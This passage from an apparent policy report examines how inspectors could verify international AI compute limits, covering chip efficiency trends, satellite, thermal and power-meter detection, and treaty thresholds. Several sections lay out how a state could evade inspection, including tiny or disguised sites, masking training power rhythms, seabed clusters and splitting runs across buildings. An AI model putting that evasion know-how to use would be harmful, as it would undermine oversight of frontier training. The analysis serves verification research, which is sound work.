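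EPRI prefers the larger sample because the smaller one, with nine chips, gives a wide confidence interval (1.3 to 1.6). But it acknowledges that the larger sample may understate progress in the chips that AI companies buy. Google's series supports the middle of the range. Its 16-bit efficiency rose 1.40-fold a year over eight years, and counting Ironwood in 8-bit raises that only to 1.53.

AMD's target deserves less weight. TechRadar reports that the company claims a fourfold efficiency gain since 2024, ahead of its schedule for a twentyfold gain by 2030. But AMD says that the 2026 result combines measurements with modelled estimates where final data were missing, and that its goal includes projected improvements in memory and networking, which may not speed up training to the same degree.

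A rate of 1.6-fold a year is therefore optimistic, but Nvidia has come close to it since the H100. The power needed for the one-year run fell from 55 MW on H100s using 16-bit arithmetic to 12 MW on Rubin chips using 8-bit in a little under four years, or about 1.5-fold a year. If both chips use 8-bit arithmetic, the rate is a little under 1.4-fold.

The 3.6 years in the table count from the H100's arrival, so most of them have already passed. Further progress will probably be slower than 1.6-fold a year, because a developer who has already switched to 8-bit can't get that gain again, and moving to 4-bit would at most double the speed once more. If hardware alone keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the power needed for a one-year run would take another two and a half years to fall from 12 MW to 5 MW. EPRI expects no theoretical limit on chip efficiency to hold back progress for at least a decade.

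### Frontier runs grow faster than chips improve

The largest runs keep drawing more power all the same, and EPRI breaks that growth down with a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows fourfold a year, run length 1.26-fold and chip efficiency 1.4-fold, power grows about 2.3-fold a year, close to the historical growth of 2.2-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports, power would grow 2.8-fold, and better chips would offset only about a fifth of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

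Power draw has clearly risen in actual clusters, though not steadily. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW. Two years later, the cluster xAI used for Grok 3 had a capacity of about 150 MW, roughly seven times as much. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* finds that the record has risen only twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, well below what 2.2-fold growth a year would give. That finding depends on the few models whose power Epoch AI can estimate, so one unusually large early cluster changes it considerably. Epoch also finds that the record power capacity for whole sites, whatever work they do, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

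EPRI expects the largest runs to grow around 2.6-fold a year through 2030, faster than before, because it thinks developers will soon stop making runs much longer. Companies can also use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of saving power. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that larger models have so far outweighed the savings from better hardware and software.

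Old record runs, meanwhile, become easy to overlook. A 100-day repeat of GPT-4's training on Rubin chips would draw less than 2 MW.

### Algorithms and the compute a capability needs

A developer who wants a given capability rather than a given FLOP count can save still more power by waiting for better algorithms, but estimates of how fast they improve differ widely. EPRI uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute language models needed fell to about a third of its previous level each year over the previous decade. AIgazine, a news site summarising data from Epoch AI, gives later estimates of three- to eightfold a year by Ho and colleagues and about tenfold by Scher, with error bars that stretch much higher. The next table shows what these rates would mean for a model equal to one trained with 5e26 FLOP today. To isolate the effect of the algorithms, it assumes Rubin chips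 and 100 days of training throughout.

| Algorithmic progress | Power after one year | Power after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 MW | 43 MW |
| Threefold a year | 14 MW | 4.7 MW |
| Eightfold a year | 5 MW | 0.7 MW |
| Tenfold a year | 4 MW | 0.4 MW |

Even at the lowest of the three rates, the run's power falls below 10 MW within two years, without the developer having to train slowly or buy anything new. Better chips would lower the figures further. With threefold algorithmic progress and a 1.4-fold improvement in chips each year, the power needed for a given capability falls to less than a quarter of the previous year's level.

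EPRI mentions a case where such a saving came much faster than any trend. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, and EPRI estimates that its training needed around 3 MW. Llama's 16,384 H100s would have drawn about 23 MW at 1.4 kilowatts each. The two models came out only months apart. But Llama was a dense model, while DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model used about one parameter in eighteen for each token, so some of the saving came from a method that other developers already knew. Comparing an efficient model with an inefficient one is therefore weak evidence of how fast such savings happen across the field.

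The higher estimates have a similar weakness, since they depend heavily on which models analysts compare and which tests they use to measure capability. A developer can tune a model to do well on a test without making it equally capable elsewhere. AIgazine also lists better hardware among the causes of the gains. If the estimates include some of that hardware improvement, multiplying them by chip efficiency counts it twice.

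Threefold a year is the safer figure for planning, and it is still enough to undermine a fixed limit. After two years, a ceiling of 1e26 FLOP would permit a model that takes 9e26 FLOP to train with today's methods, more than the reference run. Scher and Thiergart therefore list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying an agreement. To hold capability constant, an inspectorate would have to lower its FLOP limit every year, and the smallest facility it needed to find would shrink as well.

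## Tests of what satellites and power meters can detect

An inspectorate that keeps lowering its FLOP limit will eventually have to look for buildings too small for its instruments to detect. For satellite photographs, the detection threshold is usually put at 10 MW, and the run lengths above rely on that figure. The evidence for it is thin and comes mainly from one image classifier. At least one trained image analyst doubts that anyone can find even much larger sites without a tip.

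### The classifier behind the 10 MW figure

In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images of buildings by whether they show a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

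Four small sites are too few to locate a threshold. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to work at 4 MW or only at 9 MW. The four misses also do not prove that it always fails on small sites, because a classifier that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites it is based on. If there were only ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of all large sites would still have had about a 6 percent chance of finding every one. A perfect score on a hundred sites would be much better evidence, since even a classifier that misses only 3 percent of large sites would have had about a 95 percent chance of missing at least one.

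Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate either, and a search depends on it just as much. If inspectors ran the classifier on a million buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have a thousand false leads, about as many as there are real data centers above 10 MW in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis. They consider it enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest facility that a more determined search, or an intelligence agency, could find.

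Cooling equipment gives some independent support for a threshold near 10 MW. Large cooling towers only make economic sense above roughly 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW data center can fit in about 2,000 square metres. American survey data show that 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. But the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so roughly 175,000 of the smaller ones have a tower of some kind, and an analyst would have to distinguish a row of tall towers on the ground from a small unit on a roof. The operator may also use air-cooled chillers instead of towers, and these are common on ordinary buildings.

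Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW per chip. At the 1.4 kW per chip used in the calculation, 10 MW would power about 7,100 chips. The megawatt figure is more useful than the chip count because the amount of visible cooling equipment depends on power.

### Power estimates from cooling equipment

Epoch AI usually starts with a known site and estimates its size. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Analysts count the cooling units and, in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, the fans on each unit.

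Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It converts the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers into a cooling capacity. Two more steps give the power:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = power of computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

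One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit. That is about 15 MW per fan, so a single fan of this size could cool an entire 10 MW site. A site that small would have so few cooling units that miscounting by one could change the estimate by half or more.

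According to the manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, but Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost perfect in the two cases where it learned the true capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing equipment power to be within a factor of 1.4. However, the model's errors were larger at first, and Epoch adjusted it to fit the reference data, so the model may do worse on new sites. The 96 sites in Epoch's inventory average about 157 MW of computing equipment, so these checks are weak evidence of how the model would perform at 10 MW.

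Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistakenly applied its cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and estimated a power use of 1.5 GW. It realised something was wrong because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power. An inspector looking at a small, unfamiliar building might not be able to catch the error this way.

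Estimating computing speed from power adds a larger uncertainty. A 10 MW site full of Vera Rubin chips does about five times as much useful training arithmetic as one full of H100s, based on the efficiencies estimated earlier. Epoch narrows the range by identifying a site's owner and the chips that owner had recently bought, but inspectors would probably know neither for an undeclared site.

Some large data centers have almost no visible cooling. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing speed, 20,000 Trainium 2 chips would draw about 20 MW. A search for cooling equipment could therefore miss a site that draws twice the supposed threshold. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips concentrate more heat in each rack.

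### Finding sites and following them

By December 2026, Epoch's inventory covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch found most of the sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then examined them in overhead images. It found Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by scanning satellite images, but only after a newspaper had named the county. In Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

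Epoch gives priority to large sites, mostly American ones that opened in 2024 or later, so the half missing from its data is not a measure of what satellites can detect. But it warns that it may be missing many data centers under 100 MW. Most of those sites' owners have no reason to hide them, so a search of public sources alone would probably do worse at finding a site whose owner did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more doubtful about using satellites to find data centers. Its author, a trained image analyst who had worked on Epoch's inventory, looked mainly at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. The study concludes that optical images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, since even very large ones may look too generic. A nearby substation may serve someone else,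 and some sites draw power from a plant that is out of view. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, as are many substations in hot countries, so optical images don't show them.

One of the two case studies is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the public learned far more about construction progress from images than from the company's press releases. The builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A photograph taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

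The same series also shows why a search is difficult. A photograph from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, already shows two fenced construction yards on the site, but nothing in it indicates a data center. An analyst who didn't know the plans could have watched the work for months before the cooling equipment revealed its purpose, and a developer who moves into an existing building may not need much visible construction. At 10 MW, the racks for an H100 cluster would occupy about 1,400 square metres, so an ordinary warehouse would be large enough.

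The second case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where Epoch's cooling model estimated roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Gas turbines are easier to count precisely, and photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 of them, although xAI had permits for only 15. Inspectors who know a site and its legal limits can evidently catch violations from the air.

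The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centers mostly conceptual so far, which seems to conflict with the result that a classifier found every site above 10 MW. The difference may be in the task, since sorting chosen images is much easier than searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten don't describe how Clymer chose his images.

Cost is less of an obstacle for governments than for researchers. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering the 8 million square kilometres of the contiguous United States once would cost around $120 million. A useful set would probably cost more, because an analyst needs pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller to identify the main features, and even sharper images to identify the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Clouds would also leave gaps.

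The choice of threshold greatly affects how quickly a developer could complete the reference run without exceeding it. The table gives the shortest time for each size.

| Facility power | Significance of this size | H100, 16-bit | Vera Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 MW | Largest site that Clymer's classifier missed | 17 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 MW | Usual threshold | 5.5 years | 14 months |
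| 50 MW | Smallest size in the Federation's main range | 13 months | 12 weeks |
| 100 MW | Epoch may miss many sites below this | 7 months | 6 weeks |

A developer using H100s needs more than a year even at 50 MW. With Rubin chips, a run below 50 MW takes no longer than an ordinary commercial one, and only a detection threshold well under 10 MW would force it to last several years. Searches are therefore a serious obstacle to a hidden run on the newest chips if they work down to 4 or 5 MW, but hardly an obstacle if they work only at 50 MW and above.

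### Thermal images

A photograph can show that a building has cooling equipment, but usually not whether the equipment is running. Thermal cameras can help, because working equipment is warmer than its surroundings.

SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images taken from space, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. But the announcement is promotional and doesn't compare the image with the mine's metered power use. The mine is also one of the largest data centers in the United States, so the image is poor evidence of what the camera would show at a small one. SatVu launched HotSat-2, a new satellite with the same resolution, in March 2026.

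A second example, also a vendor's account of its own product, comes from SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite. It reviewed a 50 MW data center building in Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 show the rooftop cooling fully installed, but SynMax concluded from its thermal review that the building was not operating. Inspectors could use such a judgement, for instance, to check that a closed site stays closed.

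Neither company gives a minimum detectable heat output, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research. Thermal satellites therefore have no detection threshold comparable to the 10 MW figure, which is itself weakly supported.

A rough calculation shows how much resolution matters. It assumes that a 10 MW site has seven air-cooled chillers, each with a top surface of 30 square metres that is 15 °C warmer than the ground around it, and that a 1 MW site has one. A pixel 3.5 metres wide covers about 12 square metres, so each chiller would fill most of two or three pixels and stand out clearly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that Landsat's thermal images have a resolution of only 100 metres. One pixel at that resolution covers 10,000 square metres. The seven chillers together would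 raise its average temperature by about 0.3 °C, and the single chiller would raise it by less than 0.05 °C. Dark and pale roofs on the same street differ by far more. The calculation leaves out the moving air that carries away most of the heat, because that air is largely transparent to the camera.

Even in the sharper images, a warm chiller on a hospital looks much like one on a data center, and SatVu's own example was a bitcoin mine. HotSat-2's infrared band is also unsuited to measuring absolute sea-surface temperature, which matters for underwater sites.

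The coarse satellite temperature readings used in a widely reported study can't, on their own, separate data centers from other large buildings. The study, which had not yet been peer reviewed, found that land around more than 6,000 data centers had warmed by an average of 2 °C, and in some cases by 9 °C, according to Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data center industry, notes that the study used NASA temperature data with a resolution of 500 metres and that most of the sites were only about 10 to 20 MW. At that resolution, each reading covers 250,000 square metres, including roofs, car parks and surrounding land as well as the cooling equipment. A new warehouse on the same land might have had a similar effect.

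Ground measurements leave less doubt that the heat is real. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a study that compared air temperatures upwind and downwind of data centers around Phoenix. Neighbourhoods downwind were up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer. But someone has to take readings close to the site, so this method is better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching a region.

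Satellites can also measure the pollution from a data center's own power plant. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses NASA's TEMPO instrument, which scans the contiguous United States hourly with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres. The instrument detected rising emissions from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, far above the levels implied by the permit. But Colossus 2 needs nearly 1 GW. A 10 MW site with similar turbines would emit about a hundredth as much, which would be far harder to distinguish from traffic and other nearby sources.

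### How many other sites draw as much power

An inspectorate can also search electricity records. A data center draws a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power when empty. If power companies share their records, the inspectorate can list the customers with high, flat demand and compare them with the declared data centers.

How useful such a list is depends on how many innocent customers are on it. Koopmanschap and Barten compile counts from the United States government and a 2023 survey of the data center industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

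| Steady load | Data centers worldwide | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 above this size | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals and hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 above this size | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

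The 10 MW range is a 70 percent confidence interval and is probably too low, because the survey lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The survey also predates most of the recent boom in AI construction. Pilz and Heim gave no figure for 1 MW, so the middle row lies between the upper ends of the other two and isn't an independent estimate.

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the hardest of these to rule out from records alone, because they also consist of chips that run continuously. The US government has identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, and some reach 500 MW, so a mine could easily be large enough for the reference run.

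At 10 MW, the number of candidates is still manageable. Ten inspection teams, each visiting one site a day, could inspect 1,325 data centers in about four and a half months, although the factories and mines would take additional time. Inspecting 30,000 sites would take them more than eight years. At 0.1 MW, the United States alone has millions of businesses of the relevant size, and a flat load no longer distinguishes one site from the rest.

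The equipment outside also becomes less informative. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, which a 1 MW site would need, but those buildings contain 19 percent of commercial floor space. A 0.1 MW site can use packaged air conditioners like those on 43 percent of commercial buildings, and its computing equipment fits in a 12-metre container. Inspectors can narrow the list of candidates by combining power records with images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far too much electricity for its apparent purpose. This helps most at 1 MW, where either kind of evidence alone leaves thousands of possible sites.

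### Power meters at a known site

Inspectors who have found a data center may still need to know whether it is training a model or doing permitted work, such as answering users' requests. The same chips can do either, so the amount of power the data center uses won't show which it is doing, but how its power use varies over time might.

The power swings that Meta saw while training Llama 3 repeat with every training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes the cycle lasts about a second, which gives the power signal's frequency spectrum a narrow peak at about one cycle per second. A finished model answering requests also works in steps, but the mix of requests keeps changing, so its power varies over a broad range of frequencies without a lasting peak.

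The training rhythm isn't perfectly regular. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole cluster for hours. A detector that expects a fixed frequency loses the peak when the frequency drifts. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to track a signal whose frequency changes.

Their program divides a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it works out how strongly each frequency stands out from the others. It then looks for the path through the frames with the best score:

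score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of frames

A real training rhythm usually drifts slowly in frequency, so a path that follows it can score well with little penalty. Random fluctuations are strong at one frequency in one frame and at another in the next, so a path that follows them has to make many penalized jumps. The program reports training if the score exceeds a threshold, which the team set so that only 1 percent of recordings without a main training run would trigger a false alarm.

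The team tested this on simulated recordings of a data center in which one large job took up 90 percent of the AI load. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest, so the program had to detect the large run against weaker signals of the same kind. The program found all the training runs when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96 percent of them when the rhythm drifted most, with 200 recordings at each setting. The better of two fixed-frequency methods found 98 percent of runs with no drift, but only 23 percent with moderate drift.

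The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second mixes the high and low parts of a typical cycle, so the rhythm largely disappears. The readings on an ordinary electricity bill are far too coarse. Inspectors could clamp a suitable meter to the site's supply cable and seal it, so they wouldn't have to trust the operator's hardware or staff.

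At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an innocent site would trigger about three alarms a day, because each day has 288 five-minute periods. The team also judged whole days together, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

The tests included operators who tried to disguise their training. The most effective disguise hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small training experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. If the increase were the same at frontier scale, a one-year reference run on Rubin chips would need about 23 to 44 MW instead of 12, which would make the building easier to find by satellite. Nobody has shown that the increase would be the same for large models.

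All of the power recordings came from a mathematical model, because the team had no measurements from a real data center with many chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that measured real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single chip and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, but their probe took millions of readings a second. Rahman and Tajdari read the chips' own sensors once a second and identified training 98.2 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. A sealed meter at the site's power supply does not rely on the operator's sensors, but equipment between the meter and the chips may blur the signal. Meta and other operators already smooth their power draw to protect the grid, and the simulations allow for only part of that smoothing.

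The program also looks for a repeating pattern in power use, so any other load with a similar cycle could be mistaken for training. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than pretraining because the model spends much of each step writing answers, much as it does in ordinary use. The simulations did not specifically model reinforcement learning.

Being small helps hide a site from satellites but doesn't give it the same protection from power meters. A training run is easier to detect with a meter when the rhythm of its power draw stands out strongly from the other loads behind that meter. A 1 MW run that dominates its site could therefore be as recognisable as a 100 MW run that dominates a much larger one. A long run also gives inspectors more time to observe it, although a disguise that works one day may well keep working.

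Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. A smaller cluster takes longer over each step if it keeps the same batch size, so a run stretched over several years could have longer cycles than any they tested. Inspectors can extend the search to longer cycles, but the meter program then has to analyse longer frames of the recording.

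## What studies for international agreements conclude about undeclared clusters

Inspectors looking for an undeclared cluster could count chips, follow purchases and question staff, as well as use satellites and meters. Several groups of researchers have tried to judge how well such a search would work. Nobody has carried one out, so their conclusions rest on expert judgment. Most of their studies give the size of the cluster in chips but don't say how long it would run, even though a cluster too small to finish a large run in six months may still finish it in four years.

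### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. They expect the other two tasks to stay manageable even under a very low compute limit, because inspectors know where the monitored chips are and only a few factories can make new ones.

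The studies estimate that inspectors could find most sites larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners didn't try to hide them, and that smaller sites would be much harder to detect. The 10,000 figure depends on the classifier behind the 10 MW threshold. If a state deliberately hides its chips, the studies conclude that inspectors could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They describe the whole range as very uncertain.

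On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the reference run would take about 1,450 days at the lower end of that range and about 145 days at the upper end. A run of 145 days is an ordinary length for commercial training.

The supply of chips sets a rough upper limit on the size of an undeclared cluster. Of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could finish the reference run in two weeks, but a single state would have to collect nearly all of the untraced chips to build such a cluster.

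Smuggling is a more direct sign of how many chips can escape official control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. These chips went to many buyers, so the figure doesn't show that anyone has hidden a large cluster. Indictments and news reports also provide evidence of nearly 300,000 of the chips, a little under half of the median estimate.

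The largest hidden cluster in these assessments appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts and plans for advanced AI. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the reference run in 29 days. That many actual H100s would draw 700 MW, but Vera Rubin chips could finish the run in the same time on about 150 MW.

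The half-million figure is an assumption about what a cheater might have, and according to the scenario, inspectors would very likely find a project of that size. The scenario uses the figure to estimate how fast the cheater would advance. Progress would be slow, because the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario by the start of 2029, and legal AI research uses roughly half of them. The covert project could easily repeat an old frontier run but would have little hope of keeping up with legal developers. It would matter more under an agreement that had also shut down most legal computing.

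These numbers may change, because the group was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in September 2026, according to an explainer by Timewell. The explainer credits team member Halstead with leading the modelling of the covert project. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on giant clusters would fail if researchers published a much more efficient learning algorithm, because a cheater could then use modest hardware. Another participant replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow such research. If those attempts failed and such an algorithm were published, a cheater would need far fewer than half a million chips.

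The table compares the sizes in these assessments, along with two from Scher and Thiergart.

| H100s | Assessment | Time for the reference run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | A state could probably hide it (Scher and Thiergart) | 7.9 years | 7 MW |
| 10,000 | Detection gets much harder below this size (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 1,450 days | 14 MW |
| 50,000 | Searching for buildings may work above this size (Scher and Thiergart) | 290 days | 70 MW |
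| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but inspectors could not rule it out (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 145 days | 140 MW |
| 500,000 | Inspectors would very likely find it (*Plan A*) | 29 days | 700 MW |

The assessments are broadly consistent, but they draw on much of the same public evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. None estimates the probability that inspectors would find a cluster of a given size within a given time.

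### A cluster under water

A state might also try to put its chips where satellites cannot photograph them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers a seabed training run of unspecified length that uses 100,000 H100-equivalents and draws 150 to 200 MW.

Powering and cooling an underwater cluster is feasible. Submarine cables already carry around a gigawatt, and seawater removes heat using little energy. Microsoft's Project Natick, which tested sealed capsules of servers on the seabed, used only 3 percent of its power for cooling.

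The cluster would still be far larger than anything now under water. Natick's second capsule drew 0.24 MW and held 864 servers, none with AI chips of this kind. A Chinese module off Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026, but it isn't completely submerged. Even at 2 MW per capsule, which exceeds any independently verified underwater design, the training run would need 75 to 100 capsules.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. Over two years, Natick's servers failed about one eighth as often as similar servers on land, which Microsoft attributed partly to the dry nitrogen inside the capsule. But a training cluster has a vast number of optical connections, and nitrogen doesn't prevent their faults in the same way. On land, a technician can often fix such a fault by unplugging a part and cleaning it. In a sealed capsule, a broken part stays out of use until a ship raises the whole capsule.

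At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3.1, the reference run would have about 48 unexpected interruptions a day on 100,000 chips. Software could recover from most of them, but the broken hardware would accumulate. Nobody would choose this design for commercial reasons, but the study concludes that a wealthy state could compensate with spare chips and connections if it accepted a much higher cost and a long delay.

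Once the cluster was running, thermal satellites would probably miss it. A simple formula gives the warming at the surface:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

In a lake with a current of only half a centimetre per second, a 150 MW cluster 300 metres wide would warm the water by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixed to a depth of 35 metres. In summer, when a warm upper layer can confine the mixing to 10 metres, the rise would be 2.4 °C. Most coastal currents are much faster, so the rise there would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface.

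Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of an undeclared cluster's electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so inspectors would need other evidence to identify the source. They would also usually need permission to place the microphones in another country's waters.

The study predicts that construction and repairs would be easier to detect than the working cluster. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the kind of power cable the cluster would need, and few shipyards can build the capsules. The study concludes that a state could hide a cluster more easily on land, where technicians could reach the chips. Searching the seabed would therefore add little to an agreement if inspectors couldn't find clusters on land.

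### The compute limits in proposed treaties

Whether a hidden cluster could break an agreement depends on the limit, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four 2025 proposals, three from teams led by Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah and Andrea Miotti and one from Anthony Aguirre. The table adds the footprint of a 100-day run at each limit, under the same assumptions as the reference run.

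| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100s for 100 days | Power | Limits on the cluster itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1e24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah | 1e25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | None listed |
| Miotti | 1e27 FLOP | 290,000 | 405 MW | Licence above 1e17 FLOP/s, ban above 1e19 |
| Aguirre | 1e27 FLOP | 290,000 | 405 MW | Licence above 1e18 FLOP/s, ban above 1e20 |

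The reference run uses 500 times the compute that the Scher draft allows. The limits on total compute in the Miotti and Aguirre proposals would permit it with a licence, which both proposals require for runs above 1e25 FLOP.

A run that broke the 1e27 FLOP limit would be hard to hide on H100s because it would need 111 MW for a year, or 10 MW for about 11 years. But on Vera Rubin chips, it would take only 2.4 years at 10 MW.

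A search for buildings has almost no chance of finding a 1e24 FLOP training run. The 290 H100s would draw about as much power as 370 American homes, based on Scher and Thiergart's comparison of 6 MW with 5,500 homes. On Vera Rubin chips, a 100-day run would draw around 86 kilowatts, less than one full rack of the previous generation.

Allowing more time for the run reduces the footprint even further. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, would reach 1e24 FLOP in about five years while drawing 22 kilowatts. Their combined memory is just enough to hold the parameters, gradients and running averages of an 80-billion-parameter model. In practice, the model would have to be somewhat smaller to leave room for intermediate results, but memory would not prevent the run.

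A limit on total compute therefore has a weakness that a limit on cluster size can repair. Any cluster with enough memory will eventually reach the total if it runs for long enough. A second limit, on the size or speed of the cluster, sets a minimum time for a violation:

minimum time = compute limit ÷ (permitted speed × utilisation)

Under the Scher draft, a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring would need about five years to exceed the main limit. If the FLOP/s limits in the Miotti and Aguirre proposals refer to peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, Miotti bans clusters of more than 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's ban starts at 100,000. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 1e27 FLOP, and one of 100,000 would need about 290 days.

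Cluster limits are also easier to check than limits on a run's total FLOP, because inspectors can count the chips in a room, but to calculate the total they must also know what those chips have been doing for months or years. A limit defined by speed allows fewer chips as chips get faster, so better hardware doesn't shorten the minimum time, but it does shrink the building that inspectors have to find. A cluster with a peak speed of 1e19 FLOP/s draws 14 MW with H100s running in 16-bit, but about 2 MW with Vera Rubin chips running in 8-bit.

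The protection is weaker for post-training, the further training of an existing model. The Scher draft bans post-training that uses more than 1e23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would pass that limit in six months at 40 percent utilisation, or in about 15 months at the 16 percent estimated earlier for reinforcement learning.

### Dividing a run among several sites

A limit on each building would do little if a developer could divide a run among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s and imagine 20 data centers with 5,000 each. As an illustration, they suppose that this would cost 30 percent more than using a single site, which they think a state determined to break an agreement could afford. If the extra cost takes the form of extra chips, the power is:

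power per site = power of the undivided run × 1.3 ÷ number of sites

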